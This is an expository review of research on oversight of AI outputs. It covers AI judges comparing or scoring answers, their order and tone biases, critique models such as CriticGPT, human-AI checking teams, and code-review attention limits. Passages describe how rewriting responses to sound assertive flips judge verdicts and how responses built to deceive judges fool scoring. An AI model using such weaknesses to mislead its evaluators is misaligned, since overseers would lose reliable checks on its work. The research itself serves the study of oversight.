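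In another experiment, ties explain much of the gap between scoring responses separately and comparing them directly. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI judges on 403 pairs of chatbot responses, where one response used information about the user appropriately and the other didn't. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and the worse one in only about 1%. The other 35.9% were ties, because the scores were too coarse to show the difference. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time and the worse one 11.0%. Breaking the ties with a coin flip would raise the accuracy of separate scoring to about 81%.

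This may explain why comparison was clearly better for code but not for proofs. Singh and colleagues gave each program a single score, whereas the proof experiment averaged 32 judgements, which produces far fewer ties. The type of material may also matter, since two short programs for the same problem are often easy to contrast, while two proofs can take unrelated routes.

In all three experiments, the same judges saw the same material in both formats. The experiments measured whether a judge preferred the right candidate, but not whether a judge who chose correctly could also locate the flaw in the rejected one.

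### Order, tone and length

Comparisons make small differences easier to see, including differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then told a model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content or fixing its mistakes. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses directly and about 9% when they scored them separately.

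A flip doesn't prove that the new verdict is wrong, because the original preference may have been mistaken. The team therefore ran another test with formatting instructions that a program could check. When the tone was unchanged, both methods usually identified the response that followed the instructions. When the worse response sounded more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two of three instructions. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

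When two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge. Judges comparing them directly could declare a tie, but did so only 2% to 7% of the time. Ties were correct here, whereas in *PersEvalBench* they were failures because one response really was worse. Separate scoring tends to produce ties whether or not one response is worse, and direct comparison tends to produce a winner either way.

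The order of the candidates also affects the verdict. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four judges compare the responses of 12 AI systems with those of a fixed baseline. The judges disagreed much less about particular systems than they did when scoring responses separately, but they favored the response in the first position by 8.6 percentage points on average. An older study of software tasks, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), found that many judges changed their verdict when the order was reversed. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of comparisons. It doesn't remove a preference for assertive writing, because the same response is the assertive one in either order. Tripathi and colleagues found the 35% flip rate even after combining both orders.

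Separate scoring also has weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which it was more easily fooled than side-by-side comparison by responses designed to deceive the judge. Tests of single-proof grading can also reward shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that called a proof incorrect if the problem mentioned a triangle, correct if a row of three dashes appeared, and incorrect otherwise. It was right about 65% of the time on a widely used set of graded proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often get geometry wrong and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. The triangle part of the rule would be useless for choosing between two proofs of the same theorem, and the dashes would help little if one model wrote both.

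### When every candidate is wrong

Choosing the best candidate works only if at least one is good enough. In the set of 29 problems with 16 proofs each, 15 problems had no correct proof. Even a perfect selector could therefore return a correct proof for only 14 problems, or 48%. *JudgeBench* avoided this situation by discarding every question that GPT-4o always got wrong.

When Mahdavi and colleagues tried to automate their grading, they had GPT-OSS write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had GPT-5 judge each proof in its high-effort reasoning mode. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, even though it was considerably stronger than the model that wrote them. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for reference didn't fix the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgements.

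One of the accepted proofs shows what GPT-5 missed. The problem asks for which positive integers *k* the quantity

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive integer *n*. The answer is all even *k*, and the proof reaches it. To show that even *k* work, it has to show that the sum is divisible by *n* + 1. The sum counts certain tables with *n* rows. The proof places the rows around a circle with *n* + 1 positions and puts a special marker in the remaining position. Rotating the circle sorts these arrangements into groups of *n* + 1, so the number of arrangements is divisible by *n* + 1.

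The proof is correct up to this point, but the next step is the false claim that each table corresponds to exactly one arrangement, which would make the number of tables divisible by *n* + 1 too. The marker can sit in any of the *n* + 1 positions, so each table corresponds to *n* + 1 arrangements. The number of arrangements is therefore divisible by *n* + 1 however many tables there are.

GPT-5 praised the "clean combinatorial construction", but a simple test with *k* = 1 would have exposed the mistake. This part of the proof never uses the fact that *k* is even, so it would also apply to *k* = 1. For *k* = 1 and *n* = 2, however, the sum is 4, which isn't divisible by 3.

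GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 proofs correctly, or 85% (the paper reports 87.2%). If correct proofs were rare, most of the proofs accepted by such a judge could still be wrong. For example, if only 2 of 100 proofs were correct, a judge that accepted both and accepted wrong proofs at the same rate as GPT-5 would also accept about 14 wrong ones. Only about one in eight of its accepted proofs would be correct.

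Grading each proof on its own at least rejected most of the 48, whereas a tournament for either problem would have selected a wrong proof. The danger is greatest when the candidates share an error, because a judge who concentrates on their differences will skip the passage where they agree. If two derivations of 42 both use the false formula *n*² + 6, comparing them step by step draws attention away from the formula. Sampling more candidates from the same model may only repeat the mistake.

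A critic can point the judge to a suspect passage without a second candidate answer. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw only one model's answer and its defence of that answer often accepted wrong answers. Adding a critic, which might supply an input that makes a program fail, reduced judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges' verdicts didn't improve.

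### Two long outputs with different flaws

Choosing loses most of its advantage when both candidates are long and each has its own flaw. Suppose two 200-step proofs of a theorem take different routes, and one fails at step 57 and the other at step 130. As in the worked model, the judge has no matching steps to compare, so it has to search all 400.

Suppose the judge reads everything, has an 80% chance of spotting each flaw, and raises no false alarms. If the two chances are independent, the judge finds both flaws 64% of the time and neither 4% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the judge finds exactly one flaw, and the choice looks easy. The judge rejects the proof with the known flaw for good reason, but endorses the other proof, which is also wrong.

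If the judge finds neither flaw, or finds both and thinks them equally serious, it may choose for some other reason. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), AI judges compared texts that people had already rated, and the order of presentation affected their choices mostly when the two texts were close in quality. The preference for assertive writing could also matter mostly in close comparisons.

Knowing which flawed proof is better can still be useful, for instance to someone who plans to repair it. Mahdavi and colleagues found that scores out of 7 were better than yes-or-no verdicts at picking out the best of the incorrect proofs. If the aim is to decide whether to rely on a proof, the judge needs to be able to reject both, which again requires a standard for what is good enough and a separate check of each proof against it.

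## Model-written critiques of summaries and code

A judge who has to accept or reject a single output can ask a critic to search it for flaws, and then check the critic's objections. This can save a lot of work, because an objection is often much easier to check than to find. An example is the objection that the formula in the derivation of 42 fails for *n* = 1.

OpenAI ran two early experiments with AI critics, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. In both, people who saw model-written critiques reported more flaws but were not clearly better at choosing between two answers.

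### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used a task in which someone reads a text and summarises one aspect of it in up to a paragraph. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king, and the question is about the setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

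Paid labellers wrote summaries, wrote critiques and judged whether other critiques were helpful, and the team trained models to imitate them. One model learned all three tasks, so its critiques drew on the same knowledge as its summaries.

In the main test, labellers read a summary and wrote as many different objections to it as they could. Half worked alone. The others also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

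Labellers who saw model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. For model-written summaries, labellers working alone objected to 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they objected to 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the extra objections were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary left out. Omissions are easier to find in a summary than in a proof, because the critic can compare the summary with the original text.

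The extra objections could still have been false alarms. To test this, labellers wrote some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later checked whether other labellers had found it. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help from model-written critiques. Those working alone had been told to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

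The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 73% of the objections from people working alone and 71% from people with help, so precision hardly changed. But people with help made more objections, averaging 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62. These figures imply that invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

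A valid objection can also be a nitpick, too trivial to matter. In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a summary about a politician's view of human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals". All five of the model's distinct critiques were about that word, and a labeller marked three of them as helpful.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic is useful only if it can put a flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their models could recognise flaws that the models couldn't state, so they compared how well the same model could write a good answer, recognise that an answer is flawed, and state the flaw.

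To measure writing answers, recognising flaws and stating flaws on the same scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to a question and tested how well each ability could be used to pick the better one. For writing, they picked an answer at random. For recognising, they picked the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. For stating, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers picked the answer with the less severe flaw.

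Suppose the chosen answer then competes against the first of the two, with a tie counting as half a win. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice is the first answer half the time, which gives a tie, and a better answer the other half, which gives a win. Its score is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 75\%$$

Choosing summaries by whether a model recognised flaws in them gave better results than choosing by the flaws it stated. Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. But larger models were also better at recognising flaws, and the gap between recognising and stating them didn't shrink. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one helped, though the results still seemed worse than those from the model's own recognition of flaws.

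On some artificial tasks, by contrast, the model was better at pointing out flaws than at estimating whether an answer had any. When the task was to add two six-digit numbers, for example, a critique named a wrong digit and gave the correct one, and a program checked the claim. The critic could guess, and the program would reject wrong guesses. The model had no such check when it only estimated whether the sum was flawed.

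A gap in favour of recognition doesn't prove that a model has detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that the labeller's summaries often contain mistakes. It could then correctly predict that a summary is likely to be flawed without identifying what is wrong with it.

McAleese and colleagues later trained some models only to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

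### Training a critic for code

The 2022 critics learned by imitating human critiques, but people rated the human ones as more helpful. For code, McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT, which is based on a model from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of model-written critiques.

Most of the training data came from programs in which contractors had planted bugs. After planting a bug, a contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented bug. The last rating was for overall quality compared with the other critiques.

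OpenAI used the overall ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rank a new critique. It then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, in which the critic wrote critiques and learned by trial and error to produce ones that the reward model scored highly.

The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a contractor who doesn't know what is wrong with a program may be unable to check an obscure objection and may not notice what a critique missed. Critics trained only on comparisons for unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated evaluations by GPT-4.

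In one published example, the task was to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that someone could get around this with a similar directory name, since a file in "/safedir_old" would pass the check. But it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't mention writing. The paper notes that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues.

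### Planted bugs, natural bugs and "flawless" answers

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. Raters, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 62.8% of the time for natural bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but McAleese and colleagues say these reviewers don't represent the best possible human performance.

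The team examined the human critiques and found that the most important reason they did worse was that people made fewer comments. Some people also didn't know a particular Python library, and some planted bugs were hard to spot. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens and model-written ones 310. The model may therefore do better partly because it keeps listing problems after a person would have stopped.

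The critic also found errors outside code. The team ran it on many ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless" for use as training data. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

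This is good evidence that the original ratings missed real errors. But the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers with serious errors. In about three-quarters of flagged cases, the contractor didn't confirm a serious problem, though some of those critiques may have pointed out real but minor flaws. The comparison with 6% also can't separate the critic's skill at finding errors from its influence on the contractors who read its critiques.

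### More reported bugs and more invented ones

McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets the user adjust the trade-off between making critiques thorough and avoiding invented bugs, without retraining the critic.

The procedure makes the critic start by quoting part of the program, which forces it to comment on something. It generates four possible continuations, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then has to quote another passage in each, again with four continuations. After four rounds, this has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure chooses the one with the highest value of

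$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The number *λ* sets how much each extra comment is worth. Suppose three of the 28 critiques have the following reward scores:

| Quoted passages | Reward score | Total if *λ* = 0 | Total if *λ* = 0.2 | Total if *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | **2.8** |

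Setting *λ* to 0 selects the short critique. Raising it to 0.2 selects the critique with four quoted passages, and raising it to 0.5 selects the longest one, even though the reward model gives it the lowest score of the three.

The team tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. The paper plots these settings as the four points on its curve for natural bugs. Thoroughness and the number of invented bugs and nitpicks are both lowest at the two-passage setting and highest at the five-passage setting. Most of the paper's main results use the four-passage setting.

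The curve is based on how often raters scored one critic's work above another's for thoroughness and for avoiding spurious claims. It therefore shows which settings do better on each measure, but not their recall or precision. The team also didn't know which setting would be best for training a model on human feedback, because collecting separate feedback and training a model for each setting was too expensive.

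Even with the search, the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks remained "quite high". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that model reviewers other than CriticGPT also over-criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### People who edit a model's critique

McAleese and colleagues also tested human-model teams, in which contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could change it. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, a better combination than any setting of the search procedure achieved.

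The contractors' edits help explain this result. The contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. Deleting comments can raise precision but can't raise recall. Deleting both false alarms from the critic's report on the derivation of 42, for example, would raise precision from 60% to 100% but leave recall at 75%. To raise recall, a person would have to find the missed flaw at step 18, which requires reading the derivation as well as the critique.

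Raters' overall preferences don't show a clear advantage for the teams over CriticGPT alone. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, and the margins of error overlap. A team is worth using mainly when false alarms cause serious problems. It may be a poor use of a contractor's time if someone will check every objection later.

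### Short programs and disagreeing raters

The programs in these tests were much shorter than most software. In the training data, altered programs averaged 396 tokens, and 95% were under about 660, so the model's critiques were nearly as long as the code. The critic never had to work across several files or navigate a large project. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain.

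Success on short programs doesn't show how well a critic would do on long ones, where more false alarms can accumulate. Reporting only the critic's four or five best objections would limit false alarms, but it would leave most of the bugs unreported in a program that had twenty.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks. The figure for planted bugs caught is therefore more trustworthy than an overall preference such as the 62.8%, which also depends on style. In the summary experiment, labellers comparing critiques agreed about 75% of the time.

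Preferences can also depend on who is judging. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had four AI judges compare model-written and human critiques of photographs. The judges largely agreed about how similar two critiques were in substance, but for models below the frontier, they disagreed about whether the model's or the human critiques were more useful. CriticGPT's raters were people, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it is a reason not to treat a preference rate as a measure of how many flaws a critic finds.

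### Critiques as help with choosing

Finding more flaws should lead to better verdicts, but both OpenAI teams had trouble showing that it did. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare summaries. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought one person closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written ones was small and could have been due to chance. The team then switched to counting flaws because the effect was easier to measure there.

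McAleese and colleagues used competition programming problems with test suites, which gave them an objective standard. They showed contractors two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a model-written critique of each. The contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, and the critiques didn't help significantly.

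The team suspected that the critic had too little computation. They had sampled many attempts to find correct programs for problems this hard, but the critic produced only one critique per program. It was also an early version that didn't use the search procedure. False alarms may have contributed too. If a critic reports a serious bug in each program, the contractor still has to work out which bug is real.

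Elasky and colleagues later got better results on similar programming problems, though their AI judges accepted or rejected one program at a time. In their most successful coding test, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 percentage points compared with giving the judge only a defence of the program by the model that wrote it. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7 points. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and letting the models rebut each other made no measurable difference.

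In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it had no edge over the judge. The judge also checked far less once it had the critic's argument, and tended to summarise the argument instead. The experiment can't show which problem mattered more. The team concluded that a critic needs both an edge over the judge and a judge who checks its claims, but with only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis.

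### Later work on human-AI teams

People also have to check what an AI system tells them, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation might lead them to always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note that teams of people and CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They found a way for a human-AI team to outperform the AI on a different task, checking individual sentences from AI answers for factual errors.

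The AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The team therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and human verdicts otherwise, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people gained practice, the benefit of showing evidence disappeared, and the help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. The result supports giving people material for checking a claim, but checking a single sentence takes much less searching than checking a long program.

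A larger study found that help can make people worse at correcting an AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions relevant to AI safety. On questions that a model got wrong, groups of three unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time. When people saw up to three candidate answers from the same model family with short explanations, accuracy fell to 20.6%. Another form of help divided each question into parts and filled in many of the answers. It lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that its corresponding model got wrong.

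This loss was mostly hidden in overall accuracy, because people with help did better on questions that the model got right. Across all questions, accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on detailed plans for unsafe actions, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions.

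Shi and colleagues didn't test critiques, and they caution that their comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences. A critique may be less misleading than a proposed answer because it directs attention to a possible error. But it could also mislead people if they read the critic's objections and stop looking for flaws the critic missed. An experimenter could test for this by measuring recall separately for flaws the critic mentioned and flaws it missed.

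## People reviewing long code changes and explanations

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI models wrote any, so code review offers useful evidence on how people search long outputs for flaws. In a typical review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is added to the program. The change may cover a few lines or dozens of files, and the reviewer doesn't know whether it contains a bug.

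### Change size and reading speed at Cisco

One large study of how much code a person can review comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used SmartBear's tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product called MeetingPlace. According to an article on CM Crossroads, they had done 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code by the time the study ended in May 2006.

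In a study of code reviews at Cisco, reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* therefore advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reviewing SmartBear's book about the study, adds that developers did best at about 300 lines an hour or slower and became much less effective after about an hour. At 300 lines an hour, the average Cisco review of 1,280 lines would take more than four hours. A few huge changes may have raised that average, but nobody could review 1,280 lines in one sitting without exceeding the limit on either speed or time.

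Reviewers can find fewer defects per line in long changes without reading less carefully. Suppose there is one defect in every 100 lines, and a reviewer reads 300 lines perfectly and then stops. In a 300-line change they find all three defects, or 10 per thousand lines. In a 1,200-line change they also find three, or 2.5 per thousand, and miss nine. Long changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example if a developer has renamed something in hundreds of places. The Cisco study couldn't measure recall because the developers were reviewing real production code, and nobody knew how many defects it contained.

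SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the results. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, says the account seems a bit like a sales pitch because Cisco ends up using SmartBear's tool. The AgileConnection article gives its conclusions but refers readers to the book for the statistical methods. The 200-line figure is a reasonable rule of thumb from one company, but it isn't a measured limit on human attention.

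### The first file and the last

Reviewers also divide their attention unevenly within a change. GitHub and similar sites usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the team accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

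Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, so the team also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change made up of five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted bug, and the team swapped those two files for about half the participants. They didn't tell participants beforehand that there were bugs.

One bug was in a function that calculated discounts. The documentation said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this function came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The odds of finding the bug were 64% lower in the last position (18 to 32, compared with 34 to 22), and the probability was about 41% lower.

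The other bug was a missing "break" statement that made the program apply two shipping charges instead of one. When it came first, 52% of people found it, compared with 43% when it came last. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that position affects detection comes from only one bug. Some later summaries leave this out. For example, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which omits the second bug and confuses odds with probability.

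The five files totaled roughly 220 to 315 lines, within SmartBear's recommended range. Even so, only 26 of the 106 participants found both bugs, and 30 found neither. On average, the first file was visible on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of participants thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in real reviews. In 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, they checked whether the next pull request to change a file included a bug fix to it. It did for 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The trend was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the correlation between position and later fixes was only about 0.02.

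Even that small effect is hard to interpret. The team identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "error" and "fail" in developers' descriptions of their changes, and treated each fix as a sign that the previous reviewer had missed something. By this measure, 57% of all the files had a missed bug, but many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier review. Also, a file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, so the comparison mixes the effect of a file's position with the effect of the pull request's size.

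Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files reduced those odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This may be because reviewers comment most on complicated code, which is also the most likely to have bugs.

### When flaws are rare

In most of these studies, reviewers had many flaws to find. But someone checking a good AI model's work may read many sound outputs for each flawed one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied a visual version of this problem in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looked for tools among pictures of other objects, a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools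 were rare.

Signal detection theory recommends some of this, because the best criterion for reporting a flaw rises as flaws become rarer. With *d′* = 2 and misses and false alarms equally bad, Landy's formula puts the criterion at 1 if half of all items are flawed, and the critic misses 16% of flaws. If one item in a hundred is flawed, the best criterion rises to about 3.3, and the critic misses 90%. Raising the criterion this far is dangerous, though, if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

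It is plausible that reviewers, too, will miss a larger share of an AI model's flaws as the model makes fewer of them, but the experiment on pictures doesn't establish this. Someone searching a picture quickly judges whether an object is there, while someone reviewing code can work through an example or run a test. Fregnan and colleagues gave every participant code containing two bugs, so their results can't show how the same people would have done after reviewing fifty changes without bugs. A direct test would give reviewers long outputs of equal difficulty and vary only the share that contain flaws.

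### Checking an answer that is usually right

People who know that a model is usually right may also look for evidence that it is right this time. In their paper on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, Recchia and colleagues tested two ways of helping people check such a model. They compared each with plain consultation, in which a person sees or asks for the model's answer and decides whether to accept it. All participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

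In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They made an initial guess, talked with a GPT-3.5 model, and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them read arguments the model had written for both options. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

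Participants were right 55% of the time before talking with the model and 71% of the time afterward. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, though it helped on the questions the model got wrong, according to an analysis the team hadn't planned in advance.

Each person got one such question, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. The team read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the correct option. In 40 others, people had noticed contradictions in the model's answers, combined pieces of information it gave them, or both. A model whose mistakes were consistent would be harder to catch this way.

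The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The team hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects. For each question, they read a GPT-4 model's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, for a total of about 1,700 hours. Half also received a list of questions from the model that they could research to check its answer. In the last example the team published, these questions included some about the exact meanings of the two Lojban verbs on which the translation depended.

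The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did slightly worse than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The lists may not have been good enough, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people, who weren't part of the randomised comparison, did their research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time.

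Research also made people more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a later wave of the study that paid participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research had some value.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's explanation. This would be a serious problem with long outputs, because most of the claims in a flawed output may be true. In the worked model, half of the 200-step proofs had a flaw, and a proof still had a 44% chance of being flawed after a critic had read 50 of its steps and found nothing wrong. A reader who has confirmed 50 steps in a row may be much more than 56% confident that the proof is sound.

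The study doesn't isolate this effect, however. The questions were hard, and people who never saw the model's answers also got about a quarter of them wrong, so some participants may have become more confident because they found misleading sources. A randomised group that researched the same questions without seeing the answers would have helped separate the two explanations. Because every question had two options, the study shows whether people rejected a wrong answer but not whether they found the error in its explanation.

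### Missing steps in an explanation

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people to look for errors in a model's reasoning. They gave the model moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had it judge whether the behaviour was acceptable and explain why. They left some explanations intact and planted one of three kinds of error in the others. An omission removed an important premise or step, a contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that wasn't in the picture or text.

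Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The share who said yes can be turned into a rough *d′* by treating reports of errors in intact explanations as false alarms:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share who report a planted error}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the normal curve. For omissions, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75.

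| Explanation | People who reported an error | Rough *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | n/a |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 |

These values are only approximate because they pool people with different standards for what counts as an error. They suggest that omissions would be hard to spot even in a comparison. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but by the forced-choice formula from the worked model, someone shown an intact explanation beside one with a missing step would pick the intact one about 70% of the time, compared with 86% if the flaw were a contradiction.

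An omission, like the missing case in the worked model, leaves nothing on the page for a reader to point to. Readers may also fill in a missing step without realising it, or assume the writer left it out because it was obvious. The wording of the question could also have contributed, since someone who noticed a gap might not call it a "factual or logical error".

People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who read an intact explanation, with average ratings of 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Those who noticed an error gave an average of 2.0. People reported errors in 50% of hedged explanations and 41% of confident ones. These percentages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they seem to include the intact ones, and part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms on confident explanations.

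Six AI models given the same task also had the most trouble with omissions. They caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, the team ran the check five times on each of 50 explanations with an omission. Single runs caught 28% of the omissions. Five independent runs would have caught about 81% at least once, but these runs caught only 42%. Some omissions were evidently much harder to see than others, and repeating the check did little to catch the hardest ones.

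Better instructions helped more than rereading. A model given a general request to find errors caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the kinds of error to look for, the model caught 79%, with the same 20% false alarm rate. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the figure to 90%, but the model also flagged errors in half of the intact explanations. The explanations were short and the omissions were introduced deliberately, so these figures may not apply to a long proof with a missing case.

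### More code for each reviewer

Even a reviewer who reads as carefully as ever will miss more if the material grows faster than the time to read it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared human review in public AI projects on GitHub in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with review in the nine months to June 2026. Their data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

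The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, but people other than the author continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI. The share reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared with each contributor weighted equally. Review did decline for a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point later, though the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

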